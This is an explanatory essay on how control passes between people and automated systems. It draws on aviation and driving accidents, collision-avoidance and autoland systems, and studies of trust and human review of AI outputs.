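In June, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They were not yet in force in early December. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the countries in the relevant treaty six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

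The new approach relies less on fixed tests and, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), more on the manufacturer's safety management, a structured safety argument and monitoring after sale. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the handover rules. Some driving features will depend on a "fallback user" who resumes control on request, and the car must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

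Regulation 157 will remain. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new regulation, so the two regulations could operate side by side. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the United States follows a separate UN agreement, under which a country can adopt all or part of a global regulation into its own law or explain in writing why it can't.

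### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. This account follows the 2012 final report of the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. At 2:10:05 GMT the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were in the seats. One of them said almost at once that he had the controls.

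This takeover was fast by the usual measure, but the co-pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. He kept pulling back for most of the descent. The aircraft hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

The pilots knew immediately that the autopilot had disconnected, and within seconds the other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds. Their instruments still showed the aircraft's pitch and altitude, but the cockpit displayed no message that the airspeed readings disagreed, although the computers had detected it. It also did not show the angle at which the air met the wings, which determines whether an aircraft stalls.

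A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers treated the angle readings as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning returned. He could have taken the alarm to mean that he was making things worse.

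The pilots also lost track of who was flying. About a minute and a half after the disconnection, the second co-pilot announced that he was taking control and pressed the button that gave his stick priority. The first co-pilot took priority back almost immediately without saying so. The two sticks were not mechanically linked, so neither man could feel what the other was doing.

The BEA noted that the co-pilots had not trained for manual flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. But the design also made the handover difficult. The autopilot passed control to them because its information had become unreliable, and it did not show them that reason. The National Research Council proposed that future systems recognise the extent of a failure, choose a course of action and carry out a safe recovery. In this case, the blocked probes recovered within about a minute, and a system that held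 a suitable pitch and engine power might have kept the aircraft stable while the pilots worked out what had happened.

### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui

A driver on a Chinese expressway had far less time to take control. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier in Anhui province, and three people died. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The times below come from data that Xiaomi, the car's manufacturer, published on 1 April, not from an investigator's findings.

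| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The assisted-driving system is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car warns of mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns that the driver's hands are off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steering and braking |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; its last recorded speed is about 97 km/h |

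Control passed about one second after the obstacle warning, and the collision followed one to three seconds later. At 116 km/h, a driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 120 m to stop, but a car at that speed travels only about 64 m during a two-second warning. The driver responded faster than the average in the meta-analysis, and an even quicker response would have made little difference.

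The system was Level 2, so the driver had to watch the road throughout. An attentive driver might have seen signs or lights at the roadworks before the car reacted, but Xiaomi's published timeline does not show what was visible or where the driver was looking. The hands-off warning came more than seven minutes before the obstacle warning and contained no information about the closed lane.

The published times are also too coarse to show exactly who did what in the final seconds. Regulation 157 requires the cars it covers to record the time of each transfer to within one second. That is precise enough for a ten-second handover, but it would leave a large part of the emergency uncertain in a case like this one. The order of events could matter when a court or regulator assigns responsibility.

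### Can a disengaged person be the emergency backup?

Some people argue that designers should never count on a person who has stopped paying attention. The machine tends to hand over control in the situations that are hardest for it to handle, and the person then has to understand them within seconds. Long periods of supervision can also weaken the attention and skill needed to take over. Air France 447 crashed even though its pilots were professionals, awake and in their seats, and had more than four minutes to respond, which is more training and time than a driver reading a book on a motorway would have.

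Supporters of the arrangement reply that designers can give the person more warning, check that the person is ready, and let the machine reach a safe state on its own if not. These measures solve different parts of the problem.

Longer warnings work when the machine can detect the difficulty in advance. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles. A road authority could also publish the position of roadworks, so that a car could warn its driver about a closed lane from several kilometres away. Longer warnings are not possible for sudden hazards, such as a mattress falling from the lorry in front, or for errors that the machine doesn't detect.

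A readiness check can identify a driver who is asleep or out of the seat. Zhang and colleagues also recommend banning handheld devices where a takeover may be urgent, and suggest that a task on a mounted screen could be safer. The National Research Council raised the possibility of periodic supervision, in which an operator regains awareness and control at set intervals, such as every 15 minutes. This could keep the operator's knowledge of the situation from becoming too outdated, but an emergency may still occur 14 minutes after the last check.

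Handover risk falls most when the machine can reach safety on its own. Suppose a fleet issues 1,000 urgent handover requests, drivers fail to answer 10 of them, and half of those 10 end in a crash. Better alerts that halved the number of unanswered requests would reduce the expected number of crashes from 5 to 2.5. If the cars instead stopped by themselves whenever a driver failed to answer, and one such stop in 100 led to a crash because another vehicle ran into the stationary car, the expected number would be 0.1.

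The reply is convincing for cars that can make such a stop, but it also changes the person's job. Because the car can manage without their response, they are no longer its emergency backup. They help it avoid an unnecessary stop in a live lane and continue the journey, and they can take over slowly and carefully. The critics are still right about systems with no fallback of their own, including most driver assistance, where the person has to stay engaged all the time.

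Some failures will disable the fallback as well. Under Regulation 157, a car that can no longer meet the requirements after a severe failure need only aim for a safe transfer of control to the driver. Designers need to show that such failures are rare enough, without assuming that a person will always take over successfully.

Testers can find out how much a system depends on its human backup by staging the same handover with an alert driver, with one who responds late and badly, and with one who never responds. If only the run with the alert driver ends safely, the system needs an attentive driver, whatever its manufacturer allows the driver to do.

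## Passing control to the machine and settling conflicts

Control also passes from people to machines in three kinds of situation. A driver may delegate the steering on purpose. A machine may take over because the person can't act, for instance after a pilot loses consciousness. Or the person and the machine may both try to control the vehicle at once. Delegation usually leaves time to check that the machine is ready, whereas a takeover may have to start within a second or two. In a conflict, the person and the machine can keep cancelling each other's actions until neither can prevent an accident.

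### Delegating control

A machine should accept control only if it can do the job. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, lets a system engage only after a deliberate action by the driver. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over again. The system must have passed its self-check, and the road and weather must be within the conditions it was designed for.

The person also has to check what they are delegating, because a working autopilot will fly to the wrong altitude if that is what the pilot set. An airline employee who delegates a refund to a software agent should first confirm the customer, the amount and the agent's spending limit.

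The person should keep control until the machine signals that it has accepted it. Suppose a car needs two seconds to run its checks after the driver presses a button. If the driver lets go of the wheel immediately, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 60 m with nobody steering. If the checks fail and the car shows only a small grey icon, the driver may take much longer to notice that the car hasn't taken over.

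### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what an automated system is currently doing, such as when a driver lets go of the wheel wrongly believing that the car is steering. It can arise when the system never engaged, has dropped one of its tasks, or is pursuing a different target from the one the person has in mind.

An Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 after its pilot made a mistake of this kind. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot selected a mode that made the autopilot start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled speed. The pilot believed that it still did, and a glance at its switch would have supported his belief, because the automatic throttle was still switched on. The speed fell more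 than 30 knots below the target and the aircraft hit a seawall, killing three people. The NTSB concluded that the low-speed alert came too late for the crew to recover.

### Searching for confusing states

Engineers can model a machine together with its user's beliefs to look for mode confusion before anyone uses the system. Suppose a car's automation can be off, control speed only, or control both speed and steering. The driver may believe it is in any of these three modes, which gives nine combinations of mode and belief. A combination is dangerous if the driver believes the automation is handling a task that it isn't.

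The search starts with the car in off mode and the driver aware of it. The driver presses the button, and both the car's mode and the driver's belief about it change to speed with steering. The lane markings then fade, the car drops to speed only, and the driver misses the change of icon, so after two events nobody is steering. A computer program can find such paths by trying every possible event from every combination of mode and belief it reaches. The designers could then make the car keep steering until the driver holds the wheel, and repeat the search.

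The requirement that the program checks has the form

∀□ ¬*bad*

which means that no possible sequence of events ever reaches a bad state. Hajnorouzi and colleagues use this form for their combined model of a driver and an automated system.

In 2002 the computer scientist John Rushby applied the idea to a known problem with the MD-88 airliner. If a pilot adjusted the rate of climb after the autopilot had begun to level off, the autopilot stopped levelling off and the aircraft could climb through its assigned altitude. Rushby ran a model of the autopilot alongside a simple model of what pilots expected, and an automatic search found the mismatch.

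Such a search can find only the misunderstandings that the model of the person allows. Hajnorouzi and colleagues try to avoid relying on the designer's imagination by deriving their model from a psychological simulation of a driver. A learning program feeds sequences of events to the simulation, builds a small model that predicts its responses, and corrects the model when a prediction fails. The model is still an approximation, because the simulated driver can behave in more ways than a finite model can represent.

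### Taking over from a pilot who cannot act

In 2016, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled an F-16 out of a dive while its student pilot was unconscious. Auto GCAS is a run-time monitor, and the main controller it monitors is a human pilot. Older systems only warned pilots that they were about to hit the ground, which is useless to an unconscious pilot and may not help a disoriented one.

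Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the predicted path is the one the aircraft would follow during a recovery manoeuvre, and that the terrain profile includes a safety buffer. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The aircraft then rolls its wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g) until it will clear the ground.

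The system waits until almost the last moment to take control because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers worked out how long it should wait. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own limit of comfort, then rated their anxiety so that researchers could tell whether they had acted earlier or later than they intended. From these flights the developers settled on 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. Earlier efforts had measured the margin as height above the ground instead of time. An aircraft losing height at 200 m/s descends 300 m in 1.5 seconds.

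Waiting also gives the system evidence about the pilot. By then, an alert pilot would have pulled up, so one who hasn't is probably unconscious, disoriented or unaware of the danger. The system therefore needs no sensor to detect unconsciousness. But waiting leaves little time if the map is wrong or the aircraft responds slowly.

The developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues list situations in which the system must not act, including landing, aerial refuelling and flight too slow for the manoeuvre. It must also stay inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

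### How much override the pilot has

Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so an early test team let them override the automatic recovery at any time. Testing showed that an override in the wrong direction lasting only 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude, according to a hazard record from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery but let the pilot pull up harder. The pilot could still cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

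This arrangement distinguishes between a deliberate decision to take control and an accidental movement. It also lets a pilot who is regaining consciousness help. In the 2016 incident, the student woke to his instructor shouting "recover" and started to pull up during the automatic manoeuvre.

Pilots can also turn Auto GCAS off before a flight or choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying. Two arrow-shaped marks on the display move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system takes over, so an alert pilot can see it coming. Lyons and colleagues, who interviewed 15 test pilots, warn that pilots could use the same marks to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

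Auto GCAS has a good record. Lockheed Martin, one of its developers, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. These differences matter little, since in each save the aircraft would probably have hit the ground. But a count of saves doesn't measure how often the system failed to act, and the laboratory's figure that it can prevent 98% of such crashes is an estimate of capability. The US Navy will begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026).

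### Emergency autoland

Auto GCAS returns control within seconds, which helps only if the pilot recovers. Emergency autoland systems for light aircraft can finish the flight without the pilot. Garmin's version, which regulators first approved in 2020, starts when someone on board presses a button or when the system detects no response from the pilot. It chooses an airport based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and stops the engines. A pilot who recovers can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

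The first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically, broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and had chosen to leave the system in control because of icing, cloud and mountainous terrain.

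The landing shows that the system can complete an emergency flight, though a single success is little evidence of its failure rate. The takeover also became a delegation, because the pilots were able to intervene and decided not to. Controllers listening to the radio could not tell that the crew was conscious and could disconnect the system at any moment, and they might have planned differently had they known.

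### Opposite instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried the traffic collision avoidance system, TCAS, which *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes as the most common system for preventing collisions in the air. TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend, and the pilots then fly the manoeuvre.

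The sequence below follows the 2004 report of the German accident investigation bureau, the BFU.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not register it |
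| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They would probably have missed each other if the Tupolev's crew had also followed TCAS and climbed, or if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level while the Tupolev descended.

The controller was working alone at two screens, with his main telephone system out of service. He had no display of the TCAS instructions, so he could not know he was contradicting them. The BFU found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev crew's manual gave great weight to the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made clear in 2003 that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says the opposite. Once a crew reports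 such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft's flight path until the conflict is over.

### Repeated commands in the 737 MAX

At Überlingen, a crew received conflicting advice from two sources, but in the Boeing 737 MAX, software moved the aircraft's controls directly. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took that angle from one of the aircraft's two sensors, and Boeing did not explain the function in the pilots' manual.

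On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS moved the tailplane to lower the nose. The captain raised the nose with a switch on his control wheel. This stopped MCAS, but the software could start again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times before passing control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people. On the same aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault and survived by switching off the electric motor that moved the tailplane.

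Boeing warned pilots about the fault, but a second 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Its crew did switch the motor off to override MCAS, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel enough to raise the nose. When they restored power to the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Each activation could move the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees, but the software did not limit the total movement, just as a $50 limit on each refund does not limit the total refunded. An assessor who examined only one activation would have missed the danger of repeated ones.

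The accidents also raised doubts about what designers expect of pilots. GAMA (2023), a report by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, lists pilot response time, assumptions about crews and the choice of representative test pilots among the topics for reform. Sherry (2025) argues more broadly that certification criteria date from the 1960s, when operators commanded their equipment, but that operators in recent accidents were supervising automation and had to intervene.

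### Four questions for a designer

These cases suggest that before two parties can affect the same controls, a designer needs to settle who has priority, on what information, for how long, and whether the other party can tell. The answers belong in the authority table. The last row below describes the changes the FAA required before the 737 MAX could return to service in 2020.

| Case | Who has priority | Information | Duration | Can the other party tell? |
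|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The machine, unless the pilot cancels | Navigation data, a terrain map and a predicted recovery | Until the aircraft will clear the ground | Yes, from marks on the display |
| Überlingen | Unclear | TCAS measurements for one crew, a controller's radar for the other | Until the aircraft separate | The controller could not |
| Original MCAS | The pilot briefly, then the software again | One angle sensor | Repeated without limit | Pilots felt the effect but had no explanation |
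| Revised MCAS | The pilot, who can always overcome it by pulling on the control column | Two sensors, with MCAS disabled if they disagree | One activation for each event | Yes, through training and a sensor warning |

A machine with poor information can still be safe if its authority is small and brief, but a long takeover needs better evidence and a clearer signal. Designers also have to decide what happens when the machine's priority ends. MCAS was designed to treat a pilot's correction as a temporary interruption, even though the correction was evidence that the software might be wrong. A safer default is for a machine to stay off after a person overrides it, until the person turns it back on or new, independent evidence of danger appears.

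### Switching or blending

Priority is easiest to define when one party has full control at a time. Blended control instead combines both inputs, for example as

*u* = λ*u*ₚ + (1 − λ)*u*ₘ

where *u*ₚ is the person's command, *u*ₘ is the machine's, and λ is the weight given to the person. Banik and Hovakimyan describe a common version in which the machine guesses the person's goal and gives its own command more weight as it becomes more confident. They object that the result depends heavily on the guess and usually comes with no general guarantee of stability.

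A car can also blend inputs physically, by letting the driver and a motor turn the same steering wheel. Suppose the motor turns it towards a motorcyclist with a torque of 2 newton-metres and the driver turns it away with 3. The net torque away from the motorcyclist is 1 newton-metre. If the motor releases the wheel when the driver resists, the net torque rises to 3.

The 2026 simulator study by George and colleagues compared blended and switched steering to test for meaningful human control, the principle that an automated system should respond to the relevant people's reasons and that someone should remain responsible for what it does. Each of the 24 drivers completed four trials in each mode at a fixed 50 km/h. In switched mode, the motor released the wheel once the driver applied just over 0.2 newton-metres of torque.

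| Measure | Blended steering compared with switched steering |
|---|---|
| Reaction time when the car steered towards the motorcyclist | 1.33 standard deviations shorter |
| Driver's maximum steering torque | 0.57 standard deviations lower |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 standard deviations longer |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 standard deviations higher |
| Steering conflict, steering reversals, smoothness and deviation from the planned path | No clear difference |

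These results favour blending, but two of the largest differences partly reflect how the researchers measured them. They counted a response or takeover in blended mode when the driver's force opposed the motor's, but in switched mode when the driver's force made the motor let go. They defined time to collision the same way in both modes, so it is better evidence of safety, but its *p*-value was 0.03 and it was one of eight comparisons. If the tests were independent and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be 34%.

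In an exploratory analysis, drivers also rated blended steering higher for control, understanding, cooperation, safety and trust. Their sense of responsibility was similar in both modes. But feeling in control was a poor indicator of actual control, since drivers who reacted later to the failure tended to report more control. The researchers had predicted 15 links between behaviour and feelings but confirmed only one, between steering conflict and feeling misunderstood.

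Blending seems most useful when an attentive person's actions and the machine's are nearly the same, as in keeping a car centred in its lane. The driver can feel the motor through the wheel, which keeps them involved and shows them how the car is steering. Switching is better when the two plans are incompatible, as with the two controllers steering around opposite sides of a post. Designers can also combine the two methods, as the Auto GCAS team did by blocking the pilot's roll commands but letting the pilot add to the pull.

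### Should the person always win?

A simple rule would give the person priority in every conflict. People can notice things that the machine's sensors miss, and they often bear legal responsibility for the outcome. A person who can always override the machine can also stop a fault that nobody foresaw. The Lion Air captain was right to oppose the software, and a lasting override would probably have saved the aircraft.

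The rule fails when the person is confused. An unconscious pilot may slump against the controls, and a disoriented one may roll the wrong way. The co-pilot of Air France 447 held the nose up through most of a fatal stall. At Überlingen, the controller gave his instruction with less current information than TCAS had.

How to settle a conflict between a person and a machine depends on which is more likely to be right when they disagree. Suppose that in a choice between two actions, the person is wrong once in 100 cases, the machine once in 1,000, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The person alone is wrong in 0.999% of cases and the machine alone in 0.099%, so the machine is right in about 91% of disagreements. If a damaged sensor makes the machine wrong half the time, the person is right in 99% of disagreements.

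Priority between the person and the machine shouldn't be fixed. The machine may warrant priority while independent sensors agree, but it should give way when they conflict, as the revised MCAS does. Priority should also depend on how much harm each mistake would do. An unnecessary pull-up is usually much less harmful than hitting a mountain, so a brief automatic recovery can be justified even when the machine is less certain.

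Some engineers have proposed going further. An article on automatic recovery for airliners in AeroSafety World (2008) described a system that would act only seconds before a collision, after the crew had failed to respond or had responded wrongly. The first versions would have an off switch, which later versions would omit once data from millions of flights had shown that the system worked without trouble.

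That test is demanding, but not enough to justify removing the switch. By the 3/*n* rule, three million flights without a harmful activation would put the upper limit on the rate at about one in a million flights. The world's airlines make more than 30 million flights a year, so the evidence would still be compatible with about 30 harmful activations a year that no crew could stop. Keeping a deliberate override that a pilot can't trigger by accident gives up some protection against pilot error, but it lets the crew stop the system when it is wrong.

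## Keeping people's trust accurate and their skills intact

A deliberate override protects an aircraft only if its crew can tell when the automation is wrong. Pilots who trust the automation too much won't override its mistakes, and those who trust it too little will override it even when it is right. Designers therefore have to consider what people learn about a machine by working with it and which skills they lose.

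### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude that influences reliance but does not determine it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but leave it off because switching it on takes too long.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who overtrust a machine rely on it when they shouldn't. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People who distrust a machine give up its benefits, as operators in some paper mills did when they rejected automated controllers.

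Lee and See add two more properties because matching the average is not enough. The first is resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. If an airline agent's accuracy falls from 99% to 70% and an employee's confidence in it falls only from 95% to 90%, the employee's trust has poor resolution. The second is specificity. An employee whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the agent with refunds but not with rebooking. One whose trust has high temporal specificity would trust it less during a storm, when unusual cases fill the queue, and more afterward.

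People base their trust on a machine's performance (its record), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Lee and See report that trust based on several of these tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can collapse easily. This matters for a system that learns, because its record goes out of date and its process may change.

### Measuring reliance on right and wrong outputs

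Questionnaires can measure trust, but they are a poor guide to how well someone supervises a machine. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. To find out whether people rely on a machine appropriately, researchers have to measure how often people rely on it when it is right and, separately, when it is wrong.

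Suppose a machine gives 200 yes-or-no answers, of which 180 are right. A reviewer accepts 171 of the right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The reviewer has accepted 95% of the right answers but caught only 40% of the wrong ones. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

| Reviewer | Right outputs accepted | Errors caught | Agreement with the machine | Final answers right if a rejection reverses the answer | Final answers right if a rejection leads to a perfect recheck |
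|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 180 | 0 | 100% | 180 | 180 |
| The reviewer in the example | 171 | 8 | 91.5% | 179 | 188 |
| Rejects 17 outputs at random | About 165 | About 2 | 91.5% | About 166 | About 182 |
| Equally skilled but more cautious | 153 | About 13 | 80% | About 166 | About 193 |

The second and third reviewers agree with the machine equally often, although one uses judgement and the other guesses, so an agreement rate can't show whether a review is working. The last two columns show that the value of a review also depends on what follows a rejection. If the reviewer reverses each rejected answer, the pair gets 179 answers right, one fewer than the machine alone. If each rejected case goes to someone who always finds the right answer, the same reviewer adds eight correct answers.

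The cautious reviewer in the last row comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones from their general readiness to accept. A standard measure of ability is

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right outputs accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong outputs accepted)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the reviewer in the example, this is 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.39. With the same ability, a reviewer who accepted only 85% of the right outputs would catch about 64% of the errors. That means 18 more needless rejections for about five more errors caught. The trade is worth making if a missed error costs more than about four times as much as a needless rejection.

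A trainer can make a reviewer more careful by changing the instructions or the incentives, but raising *d*′ requires better information or more skill.

The 40% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 20 errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. This rate is harder to measure when the machine is more accurate. If the machine were right 99.9% of the time, researchers would have to watch the reviewer handle about 20,000 cases to see 20 errors.

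### Does combining a person with an AI help?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

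The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

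Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the worked example, where a reviewer who can't recognise most errors adds nothing by reversing answers. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The meta-analysis is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because all its experiments predate mid-2023. Its tasks also vary widely, so the averages predict little about any one of them. But AI has improved greatly since then, and there are now more tasks on which it outperforms the people who check it. If human checks still tend to lower accuracy on such tasks, they will do so more often unless designers change how the checks work.

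### Explanations and displayed confidence

Designers have often tried to help reviewers by showing them the AI's reasons or confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference across their experiments. Newer studies give more detailed results.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and then an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

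A display of the AI's certainty also affects how confident people feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who saw no explanation rated their confidence at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.68 when it was not. They rated it at 5.86 when the advice was correct and 5.70 when it was wrong. These differences are in the right direction but small, and a reviewer who feels almost as sure about bad advice as about good advice has little reason to check. The two kinds of explanation in the study changed neither confidence nor self-reported reliance.

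Explanations are more useful when they give the reviewer something to check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. The AI's stated confidence only weakly predicted when people switched. A plausible reason is that readers can compare a cited clue with the question, whereas a fluent general argument sounds much the same whether or not its conclusion is true.

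Some studies use measures that can't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without fairness explanations and 56.6% with them. With 48 participants, this difference could easily be due to chance. Even a clear drop would not have shown that participants relied on the AI any better, because the measure counted agreement with right and wrong advice alike.

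An assistant can also vary its help according to the user's current trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that this reduced overreliance when trust was high and underreliance when it was low, and made users' decisions more accurate. However, participants reported their trust after each interaction. An ordinary assistant would have to infer it, and simple methods of doing so worked poorly.

### Learning from a machine that varies

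People mostly learn how far to trust a machine by using it, but a non-deterministic machine gives each user a small and possibly misleading sample. Suppose an agent completes a task 70% of the time, and 100 employees each try it three times. About 34 of them will see three successes and reasonably conclude that the agent can do the task, while about three will see only failures and just as reasonably conclude that it can't.

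Showing users several answers to the same question would reveal how much the system's answers vary. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (2025) compared this with showing one answer and found no significant difference in mental effort, though the study may have been too small to detect one. If the extra effort is small, showing several answers would be a practical way to warn people about an unstable result. Agreement between the answers would be weaker evidence that they are correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

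Users also rarely find out about all the errors. The reviewer in the worked example rejects 17 of the 200 outputs. Without feedback, the reviewer might conclude that the machine is wrong 8.5% of the time, close to the true 10%. But nine of the rejected outputs were right, and the reviewer accepted 12 that were wrong. The reviewer's trust is accurate on average but often wrong in individual cases, and more experience without feedback will not correct it.

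Adaptation causes a different problem by making experience go out of date. Suppose an employee has checked 500 of an agent's refunds and found ten mistakes, a rate of 2%. An update then raises the rate to 6%. After 100 more refunds, the employee will have seen about 16 mistakes in 600, or 2.7%, and may not notice that anything has changed. Counting mistakes in only the latest 100 refunds would reveal the change sooner. But with a true rate of 6%, that count could easily be anywhere from 2 to 11, so the employee could also mistake luck for a change.

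### Trust after an error or an update

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) draws on earlier research showing that people tend to form a general impression of an AI, and that visible failures count for more than successes. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that a user who sees an AI fail at one task may become more sceptical in later tasks, even quite different ones. In Lee and See's terms, such trust has low functional specificity.

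People react differently to errors. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their trust had not changed after language models presented false statements as fact. Another 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Unchanged trust can be reasonable, because some participants already expected errors and decided how far to trust an answer by how much was at stake. The figures are self-reported and may not match how participants used the models afterwards.

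An update can leave users checking the wrong decisions even when it makes the system more accurate. Suppose an airline's agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 refunds, 40 of them in foreign currencies. An employee has learned to check every foreign refund and catches all 40, so ten mistakes get through. An update reduces the total to 30, only five of them in foreign currencies. If the employee still checks only foreign refunds, 25 mistakes get through, more than before the update.

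*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to see how an update has changed a system. It reports that human-AI teams can perform substantially worse after an update, then recover as people revise their understanding of the system. Experienced users are most at risk because they have the most to unlearn.

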